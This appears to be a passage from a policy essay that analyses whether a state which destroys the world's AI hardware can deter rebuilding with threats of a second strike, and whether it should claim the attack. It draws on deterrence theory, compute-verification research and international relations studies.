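Pauly counts the two governments' 2011 intervention in Libya as a broken promise, though one could argue that it had nothing to do with the weapons bargain because it came during Qaddafi's violent repression of his own people. The reason for the attack hardly matters to another government deciding whether to disarm, because a deal about one weapon won't protect it in a dispute about something else, whereas the weapon might have. When the American national security adviser proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, the North's state media replied that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then "swallowed it up by force".

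Libya has not made such bargains impossible. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, four years after Qaddafi's fall. The Obama administration had first separated the nuclear sanctions from its other complaints and narrowed the ways Congress could block relief. In 2018 the next administration brought the sanctions back.

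## What must a threat of a second strike contain?

A government that has lost its data centres and been threatened with a second strike if it replaces them can rebuild and hope to keep the new hardware, or hold back and hope that the striker leaves it alone. Assigning rough values to the outcomes shows how likely a second strike must seem to the government before holding back is the better choice.

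### The target's bet

Let V be what the rebuilt hardware is worth to the target if it survives, and K what it costs to build. A second strike would destroy the hardware and do further harm H, such as deaths or damage to the power grid. Let d be the chance that the striker detects the rebuilding in time, and s the chance that detection leads to a successful strike, so that a second strike succeeds with probability d·s. The target pays K in any case. If the strike succeeds, it also loses V and suffers H. On average, then, rebuilding is worth

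V − K − d·s·(V + H).

Holding back isn't free either, because the striker may exploit a target that has stayed weak. If A is the expected harm from that, holding back is worth −A. The target refrains if −A is at least as much as rebuilding is worth, which rearranges to

d·s ≥ (V − K + A)/(V + H).

The following cases use K = 20 and H = 40. The numbers are illustrative and in no particular unit.

| Case | V | A | Required d·s |
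|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate stakes, trusted striker | 100 | 0 | 57% |
| Moderate stakes, distrusted striker | 100 | 30 | 79% |
| Very high stakes, trusted striker | 1,000 | 0 | 94% |

To reach 94 percent, d and s would each have to be about 97 percent. A striker with a 90 percent chance of detecting the work and a 90 percent chance of then destroying it would have an 81 percent chance of doing both. That is enough for the first target and just enough for the second, but not for a state that thinks AI will decide the balance of power.

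Distrust can make the threat useless. Once A exceeds K + H, which is 60 in these examples, the target would rather rebuild and lose everything again than comply, even if a second strike were certain. Threatening further harm helps, up to a point. Coercion by denial alone (H = 0) would need 80 percent in the first case instead of 57. But to bring the third case down to 57 percent, the striker would have to threaten about eighteen times as much further harm, and the target might doubt that anyone would carry out such a severe threat.

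The inequality assumes that the target weighs costs rationally, which a government may struggle to do just after an attack. The values of d and s have to be the target's own estimates, because it acts on what it believes. A striker can use satellites the target doesn't know about to catch it rebuilding, but those satellites won't have discouraged the target from starting.

### A demand precise enough to obey

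A target can't comply unless it knows what counts as rebuilding. A demand for "no AI hardware" would cover many phones. A usable demand has to specify which chips it covers, how many of them anyone may run together, and what people may use them for.

The most careful drafts of such rules come from people who want a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want Washington and Beijing to head a group of states that would cap the size of training runs and curb dangerous research, but leave current applications alone. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare this draft with seven other proposals, four of the eight having numerical limits. The strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and the two loosest would ban them above 10^27. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total measures how much computing went into a model.)

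The limit a striker chooses determines what it would have to look for. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. If it runs at 40 percent of that speed in practice, a thousand H100s would reach the strict limit in a month, so a striker enforcing that limit would have to look for server rooms. Even a hundred thousand H100s would need more than nine months to reach the loose limit, so a striker enforcing that one would be looking for some of the largest buildings in the industry.

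Rules about how AI hardware is used are harder to enforce from outside, since a data centre that answers customers' questions looks much like one that trains a new model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, under one scheme by installing special monitoring hardware inside them. But that needs the owner's cooperation. A striker that couldn't get it would have to forbid the machines it can see, including many it has no objection to, and the target would then have more to gain by disobeying.

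A precise demand also goes out of date. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so any limit has to come down over time. A treaty could schedule the reductions. If a striker demanded them instead, each new reduction would look like the escalating demands the target had feared when it first considered complying, and A would rise.

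### Finding what people rebuild

Chip factories are the easiest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build covertly today, and they expect this to hold for some years. Only one company makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and its deliveries are easy to spot. A factory also takes about three years to build, which would give a striker plenty of time to notice it. If the first strike destroyed the factories, d might be close to 1 for years.

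If the factories survived, the striker would have to find data centres, and smaller ones would be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because a site with 100 H100s draws no more power than millions of other commercial customers.

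The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it rests on one open-source project, whose image classifier caught every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out.

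The alternative is to track the chips. From Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips as traceable to the company that owns them, and guess that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, is more hopeful. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it thinks the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of today's stock would be some 300,000 chips, which could reach even the loose training limit in about three months if they were gathered in one place. Hiding that many in one building would be very hard, so the more realistic worry is smaller sites working together, which new training methods are making easier.

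The AI Futures estimate is for two governments that have made a deal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists other methods that work best with cooperation, such as inspecting suspect sites, reading suppliers' records and checking building plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. A state that strikes alone would have satellites, spies and informers, and perhaps a few suppliers who talk out of fear.

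In practice the target can also choose how much to rebuild. A threat that works against large sites but not small ones will push the target towards small, concealed sites, where it gives up some of V in return for a much lower d. That might satisfy a striker worried only about the largest training runs, but it would be a poor result for one that wanted the hardware gone.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) goes further and argues that seeing the hardware may not be enough. It makes four objections to MAIM, in which rivals watch each other's progress towards superintelligence. Chips and data centres are weak proxies for progress, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when it surprised American policymakers with a cheaply trained model. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. The work is spread across many laboratories,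 often with several sites each. Spying can also lead to escalation, because an agent who monitors a project can steal from it.

The objection about proxies is weaker against a ban on hardware than against MAIM, because the striker only has to count machines, not judge how close anyone is to a breakthrough. The target's speed is the more serious problem. If the target can fit out an empty building in a few months and train a model in a few more, the striker may find the site after the target has already got what it wanted from the hardware. The target then loses much less than V when the hardware is destroyed.

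AI Frontiers also warns of false alarms. In its example, American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a dash to superintelligence. A target could be struck by mistake even if it complies, so the expected loss belongs in A. If a government with moderate stakes thinks complying still leaves a one-in-four chance of losing 40 to a mistaken strike, A rises by 10 and the required d·s rises from 57 to 64 percent. A striker that acts on weaker evidence will catch more real violations, but it will also give innocent governments less reason to keep complying.

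### A weapon that works twice

Detecting that a state is rebuilding is of little use without the ability to stop it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that threats of sabotage restrain AI development only while states can both observe and disrupt each other's projects. They think both conditions probably hold now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. A first strike might change it by showing the states that were hit what to defend against.

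How much the striker loses by revealing a weapon in the first strike depends on the weapon. A missile still works when the target knows about it, although the target can build deeper underground or buy air defences. A cyber weapon usually depends on a particular flaw in somebody's software. Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that a flaw unknown to the software's maker stays usable for almost seven years on average, but an attack on the world's data centres would set many capable engineers looking for it. The owners would fix it before they switched on the replacements, and s would fall close to zero unless the striker had other weapons in reserve. A large state with a big cyber programme might well have them, but the target would have to guess.

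The striker could remove the guesswork by showing what it has left, but it might lose the weapon that way. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls such weapons clandestine capabilities. A hidden one deters nobody, but the other side may not believe a bare claim that it exists, and a demonstration may teach them how to counter it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability it had lost.

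Green and Long say that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should ask whether it could replace the capability and how easily the other side could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the Americans had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly cheaply, so the Americans kept the programme secret. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept them was not unusual, and the Soviet air-defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications because of the release. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long again find that states are more likely to signal a secret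 capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary may struggle to respond.

By this test, a striker with only one method of attack, which it couldn't replace, should say nothing about that method and probably can't sustain a threat at all. If it has several methods, it can use one up and still have others.

A state can also show an effect and hide its cause. The United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting Soviet intelligence learn that they worked while feeding it false details about how. In 1988 the CIA still saw no sign of a Soviet counter. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach. A navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain range and keep the missile's technical data secret. A strike on AI hardware would likewise show everyone the result, and s would not fall as long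 as nobody worked out the method. The method may be harder to hide than stealth was, though, because the owners of the data centres would have the wreckage to study, while Soviet engineers had no stealth bomber to take apart.

Holmes adds that a weapon kept entirely secret may fail when its owner uses it, because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. The second weapon a striker has been saving would have this weakness.

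### The will to strike again

Even a striker that could destroy the new hardware might decide against it. By then its threat would have failed to prevent rebuilding, and carrying it out would bring more danger and expense. The target may expect the striker to hold back for these reasons.

The economist Reinhard Selten studied this problem in 1978 with a story about a chain store. The chain has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival does, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both, or share the market. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. The rival in the nineteenth town can foresee this, so it knows a price war there would gain the chain nothing either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he thought a sensible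 chain would fight early on and scare off most of its rivals.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt about the chain resolves the chain-store paradox. If rivals think there is a small chance that the chain will always fight, whatever it costs, then even an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early, so that rivals keep thinking it might be that kind. Early rivals therefore expect a price war from either kind of chain and stay away.

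The same calculation applies to a striker facing several governments in turn. To isolate resolve, assume that it detects all rebuilding and that every strike succeeds. Let q be the chance of a strike that would stop a single target, as given by the inequality. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the first of n targets holds back if it gives a chance of more than q^n that the striker is the kind that always strikes. (This requires that the striker gains more from each target that holds back than a strike costs it.) For the three cases above, the first target would need to believe at least this much:

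| Case | One target | Two in turn | Ten in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate stakes, trusted striker | 57% | 33% | 0.4% |
| Moderate stakes, distrusted striker | 79% | 62% | 9% |
| Very high stakes, trusted striker | 94% | 89% | 55% |

With ten targets and moderate stakes, a very slight suspicion that the striker is a fanatic is enough. That helps much less with AI hardware, because the two governments that matter most are also the most likely to think the stakes very high, and the bottom row puts the required suspicion at 89 percent for two targets. They might also rebuild at the same time rather than one after the other. And the rivals in Selten's game can't attack the chain store, whereas a major power can retaliate and make each round far more harmful to the striker than the last.

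In the model, a single unanswered violation permanently ruins the striker's reputation, because a striker that always strikes would have responded. This is another argument for a loose demand. If the striker bans every cluster of a thousand chips and a government openly builds one, the striker has to attack over something trivial or reveal that it was bluffing. A limit that only a huge data centre could break would be tested less often, and the striker would have more reason to attack when it was broken.

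The first strike is also limited evidence of resolve. It shows that the striker was willing to attack when it had the advantage of surprise and could destroy the whole world's AI hardware. To deter rebuilding, the striker needs a reputation for attacking an alert victim again to destroy a single replacement, and only a second strike would establish that reputation.

### What a claim changes

When an attacker publicly claims a strike and threatens another, some of the factors in the target's decision to rebuild stay the same. The hardware is worth as much as before, and building it takes the same labour and materials, though lenders may charge more to finance it. The chance of detection hardly changes either, because satellites work equally well whether or not their owner has claimed the strike. An attacker that has claimed it can openly demand inspections and offer rewards to informers, but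 the target also learns whose satellites and spies it has to hide from.

The effect on s depends on who makes the claim. If the claimant is a major military power, the target can look up roughly how many missiles that power has and will probably raise its estimate. If the claimant turns out to be a small state that got lucky with malicious software, the estimate will fall, and the striker would have done better to stay anonymous and let the victims imagine a more dangerous attacker. A claim may also help the victims' engineers work out how the attack was carried out, since knowing the attacker narrows the possibilities. It also builds the striker's reputation by linking separate attacks, so that the third government to be attacked knows what the same striker did to the first two. Whether a recognisable pattern of attacks could do this without a name is a separate question.

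Besides threatening the new hardware, a known striker can make trade or the safety of other installations depend on the target not rebuilding, and so raise H. An anonymous demand can be just as precise, but a target that knows who made the demand can ask what it means and negotiate exceptions.

Claiming the strike has its least predictable effect on A. A striker that has identified itself can offer assurances and be held to them, which should lower A, but complying then means publicly surrendering to a named enemy, which raises it. If that humiliation added 30 to A in the first case, the required d·s would rise from 57 to 79 percent, so the claim would have to make a second strike look 22 percentage points more likely just to offset the humiliation.

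## Does the target need to know who struck?

The basic case for claiming a strike is that it helps the target government judge the threat of another. A striker can state its demands in an unsigned message, but the government also needs to judge whether the striker could attack again, whether it would, and whether it would hold off if the government complied. The answers depend on the striker's weapons, temper and honesty, which are hard to judge without knowing who it is.

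Much of the writing on cyberattacks agrees that the target needs to know who struck. Blagden's *Deterring Cyber Coercion* (2020), which sets out to refute this view, quotes several people who hold it, including Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who write that coercion in cyberspace "requires attribution to be effective". One reason, given in Pischedda, Cheon and Moller's *Can you have it both ways?* (2024), is that targets often work out the demand from the attacker's identity. After an explosion with no message, a government that suspected Russia would guess at different concessions than one that suspected Iran. After a strike on AI hardware, American officials who blamed China might think the United States had to slow down, while officials who blamed people afraid of AI might think everybody had to stop.

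*Attribution, delayed attribution and covert cyber-attack* (McDade, 2014), a thesis by an American naval officer, gives an early argument for claiming attacks. McDade finds that neither international law nor US policy obliges a state to admit a cyber operation, but that an admission can show what the state is able and willing to do. He also asks whether the admission should come before the attack, immediately afterwards or after a delay. A delay might suit a striker that had destroyed the chip factories, because it could stay silent for years and claim the strike only if somebody began to build a new one. By then, though, the victims might have blamed the wrong country and retaliated against it.

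### Signals sent in secret

States have often tried to send messages through operations they never admitted. *Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo, 2017) mentions Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia, and uses declassified documents to study Soviet and American covert interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. Rivals and local allies noticed the secret weapons shipments and drew conclusions about the sender's resolve. The shipments were believable as signals because the sender couldn't get the money and weapons back, the other side might escalate in response, and the sender's leaders risked trouble at home.

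O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds the argument persuasive overall but notes that all three costs are usually lower for a secret operation than for an open one. A rival might therefore take secrecy as a sign of weakness. By O'Rourke's count, the United States attempted regime change covertly 66 times during the Cold War and overtly only 6 times. In cases such as Guatemala in 1954, American leaders knew an invasion was more likely to work but didn't think the stakes justified one. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that when a leader can't realistically act in the open, rivals compare the secret operation with doing nothing, so it looks fairly bold. O'Rourke replies that it is unclear how costly open action must be before it counts as unrealistic.

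A strike on a nuclear power's data centres would probably pass that test. O'Rourke also complains that the covert operations in the case studies seem to show only that the state was willing to carry out such operations. That complaint also matters less here, because a striker threatening to destroy new AI hardware has to show only that it would do the same thing again. But the better it hid its role in the first strike, the less retaliation it risked, and the less that strike proves about its resolve.

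The larger difficulty is that the rivals in these cases generally knew whose operation it was. Carson and Yarhi-Milo define covert action as hiding the sponsor's role from most audiences, and the rival may not be one of them. During the Korean War, for example, American officials had intelligence that Soviet pilots were flying in combat and kept it quiet. A Lawfare review of Carson's book *Secret Wars* describes a pattern of great powers knowing about each other's secret interventions and colluding to hide them so that a war wouldn't grow. These cases are evidence that an unclaimed strike can send a message when the victim knows who carried it out, but not that it can when the victim doesn't know.

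Collusion would also be harder after a strike on AI hardware. The Korean War was fought on someone else's territory, but this damage would be at home, and the public would want to know who caused it. In an interview with E-International Relations, Carson advises rivals not to expose each other for publicity. Pischedda and colleagues note that many victims expose the attacker anyway. Estonia, for instance, publicly blamed Russia for the 2007 cyberattacks.

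### Victims who are sure without proof

Even without good evidence, a victim may also be certain who attacked it. Pischedda and colleagues argue that this happens because there are usually few plausible culprits and because anger makes people feel certain, want somebody to blame and dismiss evidence that doesn't fit. They tested this on 402 American adults, who read about a fictional terrorist attack on either their own country or another one. A fictional armed group had probably carried out the attack but hadn't claimed it. Everyone had the same evidence, but those whose own country had been attacked were more likely to blame the group with confidence, and anger accounted for part of the difference. A fictional attack can't make people as angry as a real one, so the real effect may well be larger.

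This is meant to explain how an attacker can send a message to an angry victim while calmer onlookers remain unsure and don't support retaliation. But if someone destroyed much of the world's AI hardware, most of the powerful states would be victims, leaving few calm onlookers. The victims might also disagree about the culprit. Washington and Beijing, for example, might each be sure that the other was responsible. Each would then read the demand as its rival's attempt to get ahead, and would be relying on the restraint of a government that hadn't carried out the strike. A believable claim of responsibility would correct both mistakes and might prevent a war between two innocent countries.

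### What the demand gives away

Blagden argues that coercion doesn't require the victim to know who the coercer is. A coercer has to reveal what it wants, and so reveals something it values. The victim can threaten that interest without knowing exactly who holds it. If an unidentified NATO country attacked Russia's computers, for example, Russia could retaliate against something all NATO members care about.

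His main example is Stuxnet, the malicious software found in 2010 that had sabotaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran couldn't tell from the attack alone whether it came from the United States, Israel or one of their allies, but all of them cared about the security of America's partners in the Middle East, which Iran could threaten. Blagden thinks Iran failed to deter such attacks because it was too weak to make serious threats, not because it lacked a name. (He admits that Stuxnet was meant to cause damage, not to send a threat, although he thinks the damage then served as leverage for coercion outside cyberspace.)

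Blagden is advising victims, but his argument also matters to a striker. A striker can make a clear demand without signing it, but anonymity protects it less than it might hope, because suspicion falls on whoever benefits from the demand. A state whose own data centres had survived would be an obvious suspect.

If the striker really wants nobody to have AI hardware, the most direct way to punish it is to rebuild. Victims could answer each threat by promising to build twice as much, or to build where nobody could find it. This wouldn't work against a striker that wanted only to get ahead of its rivals, but victims could threaten the lead it had gained.

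Blagden acknowledges that his remedy also has drawbacks. Punishing an interest that several states share will hurt innocent states, and an attacker may doubt that the victim would go through with it. A third country could also stage an attack to frame another. He suggests that a framed state could clear its name by renouncing whatever it had gained from the attack. After a strike on AI hardware, that might mean helping the victims rebuild, for instance by sending them chips. If enough innocent states did this, a hidden striker would have to help repair the damage it had caused or stand out by refusing. But many innocent states would also refuse, because they were short of chips or were glad to see a rival fall behind.

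### Remaining a suspect

Brown and Fazal find in *#SorryNotSorry* that states accused of a cyber operation typically refuse to comment, or issue statements that sound like disavowals but don't disavow anything. Research has mostly treated claiming as a yes-or-no choice and overlooked these ambiguous responses.

Brown and Fazal argue that ambiguity keeps a crisis stable while leaving open the possibility that the state was responsible. An admission would confront the victim with a challenge it might feel obliged to answer, whereas a refusal to comment gives it less to answer. Other states, meanwhile, go on wondering whether the suspect has the weapon and would use it again. (Israel's silence after it bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 is a well-known case outside cyberspace.)

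This is more useful than a flat denial for a striker that wants to stop others from rebuilding. It can keep its rivals afraid of it, talk about AI in general, and let them connect the two. But a state can't openly promise to stop something it hasn't admitted doing. It can say that countries that give up AI hardware have nothing to fear, but if another data centre then burns, it can blame somebody else.

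Ambiguity may also depend on the modest scale of most cyber operations. Governments tolerate "no comment" about stolen files or a disabled website, but after losing most of their AI hardware they might treat it as a confession. Other states might also refuse to comment, to suggest a capability they lacked. The striker's hint would then be only one of several.

### Telling only the victim

*Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) distinguishes keeping a cyberattack secret beforehand from hiding who carried it out afterward. Attackers nearly always need secrecy beforehand, because a warning lets the victim repair the weakness. Hiding their identity afterward is a political choice. Spies have no reason to reveal themselves because they don't need the victim to do anything, but coercers do, and by claiming past attacks they can convince the victim that they are capable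 of more.

The coercer can make that claim publicly or privately. A public claim also builds the coercer's reputation with other potential targets. A private claim gives up most of that reputation, but it lets the victim pretend not to know who attacked it, so the victim can give in without facing pressure at home or abroad to retaliate. Poznansky and Perkoski expect private claims to make success more likely and escalation less likely. They can offer little evidence, because outsiders can't tell whether a government is hiding what it knows or doesn't know who attacked it. Successful private threats are missing from Sechser's record of compellent threats for much the same reason.

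Many theories of signalling imply that private messages shouldn't work. A public threat can be believable because backing down later would damage the sender's reputation. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) uses this reasoning to explain why American officials spoke openly about plans to target Russia's leaders with information warfare if Moscow meddled in that year's election. A hidden striker can't make its threats believable in this way, because nobody would know who had backed down.

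Yet private messages sometimes change minds. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* begins with a nineteenth-century case in which Germany told Russia confidentially, and as delicately as it could, that it couldn't guarantee to stay neutral if Russia fought Austria. Germany hadn't staked its reputation in public or made any obvious sacrifice, but Bismarck thought the message had created a "new situation" between the two countries. Russia now had more reason to expect Germany to fight for Austria, and perhaps less reason to count on German support in general.

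The risk of losing Russia's friendship may have helped make the German warning believable. A striker has little friendship to lose with a government whose data centres it has just destroyed, so it would risk almost nothing by sending a vague private warning. Privately claiming the strike is riskier, because the victim can publish the striker's name or use it to choose a target. No state would take that risk lightly, so the victim has good reason to take the claim seriously, provided the striker can prove that the claim is true.

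Poznansky and Perkoski allow one exception, in which a coercer doesn't need to identify itself. In 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace stole Sony's files and demanded that it not release *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. North Korea, the main suspect, disavowed the attack, but the threat partly succeeded, at least in part because Sony knew the hackers had the files and could use them to do more harm, whoever they were. A striker's threat is weaker in this respect, because the hackers already had everything they needed to hurt Sony again, whereas burned data centres only show what the striker could do once.

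### An explosion at a NATO base

The most direct evidence on whether claiming an attack helps coercion comes from an experiment in Pischedda and Cheon's *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (2023). Pischedda and Cheon surveyed 854 US residents in May 2022, with quotas to match the census for gender, age and education. All respondents read about an invented explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was sending weapons to Ukraine. They also read that President Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the weapons kept coming, and that intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but couldn't rule out an accident. Respondents were randomly assigned to versions that differed only in whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility.

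Researchers asked people whether they favoured complying with Russia's demand to stop the weapons, and whether they supported an air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine or going to war against Russian forces there. People were less likely to favour complying when Russia denied responsibility, but the denial made no statistically significant difference to support for either military response. In this scenario, then, disavowing the attack weakened the coercion and brought no detectable protection from retaliation.

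Pischedda and Cheon offer two reasons why silence might weaken a threat. It can make the attacker seem unwilling to run the risks of acting openly. It can also look deceitful, and people may not expect an attacker that lies about its attacks to keep a promise to stop them. Either reason could explain the result, but it could also be that some people who read a disavowal believed the event was an accident and saw no reason to make concessions over it. Nobody would mistake the destruction of much of the world's AI hardware for an accident, so this part of the effect, if it exists, wouldn't apply to such a strike.

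The finding on retaliation is also uncertain. If the two groups were equal in size and about half of each supported a response, an experiment of this size would miss a true difference of five percentage points about 70% of the time. A later experiment, *Denying the Obvious*, did find that a disavowal reduced the desire to escalate.

People in both groups already knew what Russia wanted and who the main suspect was. The experiment therefore compares two ways a likely culprit could behave, and provides little evidence about a striker the target can't identify. It also leaves out the non-answers that Brown and Fazal consider typical. A state that refuses to comment may seem less deceitful than one that lies, and might lose less of its leverage.

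It is harder to say how far ordinary Americans' answers apply to governments. Officials would have secret intelligence and more time to think, and they would be held responsible for the result. Pischedda and colleagues expect officials to blame attackers much as the public does, because emotions affect officials too. But that concerns only how people decide who is guilty. A government that is sure who attacked may still disagree with its voters about whether to give in.

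The stakes differ even more. Most of the respondents would have lost little by stopping weapons for another country. A government asked to give up its AI industry might think it was giving up its place in the world. In the earlier example with very high stakes, a second strike had to look 94 percent likely to succeed before the target would hold back. A claim that made the threat somewhat more believable could sway a government that was close to giving in, but a government with that much at stake might be far from giving in. The experiment is modest evidence that claiming makes compliance more likely, but we can't tell from it whether the increase would matter for AI.

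### Which parts of the threat need a name

If the striker states its demand explicitly, it doesn't need to name itself, but it does need to offer some proof that it carried out the strike. Poznansky and Perkoski note that terrorist groups often compete to claim the same attack. After a strike on AI hardware, several groups might send contradictory demands, and a government trying to obey wouldn't know which to follow. Whether an anonymous striker could provide that proof is a separate problem.

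The target can see from the wreckage that someone was able to destroy the hardware once, but knowing who struck helps it judge whether they could do it again. Poznansky and Perkoski think claims are most useful to groups that nobody had thought very capable, while a great power's abilities are already fairly well known.

The first strike is some evidence of resolve even if the target doesn't know who carried it out. But an attacker that wants to put its reputation behind the next threat has to be identifiable. Otherwise it can ignore a violation without damaging its reputation, and the target knows this.

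Assurance, the promise to spare states that don't rebuild, is the part of the threat that most depends on the target knowing who struck. If an anonymous striker breaks that promise, the target can't hold anyone responsible or punish the breach. It also can't tell what else the striker wants, or whether a harsher government is about to take power in the striker's country. An anonymous striker might earn some trust by attacking only states that rebuild and leaving the others alone for years, but the target has to decide whether to rebuild long before then.

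A private claim could give all of this to one government. The two sides could then negotiate inspections and exceptions, with much less humiliation than under a public ultimatum. The target could hold the striker to its promises by threatening to reveal who struck.

But the secret becomes harder to keep as the striker tells more governments. If each government independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is about 35 percent for ten governments and 12 percent for twenty. After a leak, the striker would face the same retaliation as if it had claimed the strike, and the governments that had quietly obeyed would have to explain why in public.

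Even if private threats stayed secret, governments would have trouble coordinating. A government might give up AI hardware only if it knew its rivals were doing the same. If the threat were public, each government would know that the others had heard the same demand, but if it were private, a government couldn't tell whether a rival had received the same threat, a milder one or none. The striker could describe its talks with the others, but the government would have to take the striker's word for it.

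The companies that own most of the hardware also wouldn't know who was responsible. A government that had received a private claim would have to stop them from rebuilding without giving the real reason. It could refuse permits and cite electricity shortages or the dangers of AI, but the companies would probably sue, and legislators would ask questions.

The striker could begin by telling only Washington and Beijing, the governments that matter most. On the same assumption, the secret would have an 81 percent chance of being kept. If one of them is the striker, it would only have to tell the other. Telling these two might be enough while their countries have most of the chips and most of the money to replace them. But each time another country became able to build a large data centre, the striker would have to tell its government too.

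## How much extra retaliation does a claim invite?

Claiming a strike tells the victims whom to retaliate against, but they might have identified the attacker and retaliated anyway. Only the extra retaliation counts against making the claim. How much there is depends on how well a silent attacker can hide, and on whether victims retaliate less when nobody has admitted the attack, even if they are fairly sure who did it.

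### Why a victim might hold back

Doubt about who carried out an attack can keep a victim from retaliating for a long time. In October 2000 a boat packed with explosives rammed the destroyer USS Cole in Aden harbour, Yemen, and killed American sailors. As Pischedda and colleagues recount, the US government suspected al-Qaeda, which had vowed to drive American forces out of Muslim lands but had not claimed the attack. Neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush retaliated, because they lacked the evidence to "nail down responsibility with certainty". Better evidence may turn up later, but by then a government may find it politically hard to respond, so silence can protect even a striker that the victim eventually identifies.

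An attacker's silence also lets the victim save face. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus imagine a professor who forbids outside reading in class. If a student reads on a phone, the professor can ignore it without losing authority, because others could believe he didn't notice. A student who holds up a newspaper makes that much harder. An openly claimed attack is like the newspaper, because other states will draw conclusions from the victim's failure to respond. Even a denial that nobody believes shows some respect for the victim's reputation, so the attack looks less like a dare.

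Secrecy also spares leaders some pressure from their own public, since voters who don't know about an attack can't demand revenge. Carson gives this as one reason Washington kept quiet about the Soviet pilots in Korea. Everybody would know about a strike on AI hardware, so a government could hide only the culprit's name.

Victims may also struggle to get support from other countries. After the attack on Saudi oil facilities in 2019, Carson wrote that a harsh military response would look illegitimate and endanger allies' support as long as nobody could definitively attribute the attack to Iran. Earlier that summer, the United States had blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman and lobbied its allies hard, but Japan and Germany thought the evidence was insufficient.

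In an experiment on anger by Pischedda and colleagues, when nobody had claimed the attack, 51 percent of people whose own country had been hit confidently blamed the suspected group, against 34 percent of onlookers. When the group had claimed it, there was no significant gap. About 33 percent of people in the victim country described their main feeling as anger, against 20 percent of onlookers, who were more often confused.

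So a claim may do more to persuade the victims' allies to join the retaliation than to convince the victims themselves, though this matters less if most of the powerful states are victims. But people in the victim country were also more often afraid, and fear tends to make people less certain and more careful with evidence. A country that was more frightened than angry after losing its data centres might be slower to blame anyone.

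### Retaliating on a guess

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that must decide whom to punish without knowing which of several potential attackers attacked it. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a noisy signal, which is evidence that points to one attacker more than another but may be misleading. It can retaliate against one suspect, several or none.

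The defender can make three kinds of error:

- A false alarm is an attack that the defender thinks it has detected but that never happened.
- A detection failure is a real attack that the defender misses. While the Stuxnet software was wrecking Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians put the damage down to faulty parts, bad engineering or saboteurs at home.
- Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 American investigators at first blamed Iraq for break-ins at military computers that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

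Nobody could overlook the destruction of much of the world's AI hardware, so misidentification is the main worry here.

The defender's rule is simple. Let β be the probability it gives to a suspect's guilt after seeing the signal, and let y be the benefit of retaliating, measured as a fraction of the extra cost of hitting an innocent state. It retaliates if

β ≥ 1 − y.

If y is 0.25, the defender needs to be 75 percent sure. It arrives at β by combining the evidence with how likely each suspect was to attack beforehand. The main result is that when one suspect becomes more aggressive, all the others do too, because the defender blames the aggressive state for more of the attacks it sees and the others run less risk of punishment for attacking. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence deliberately hid behind North Korea's reputation in 2018, when it attacked the opening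 ceremony of the Winter Olympics from North Korean internet addresses.

A state that hides its role in a strike is therefore safer from retaliation when more states seem able and willing to carry out such an attack. Governments that openly discuss sabotaging each other's AI projects, as MAIM encourages, would make the attacker harder to identify.

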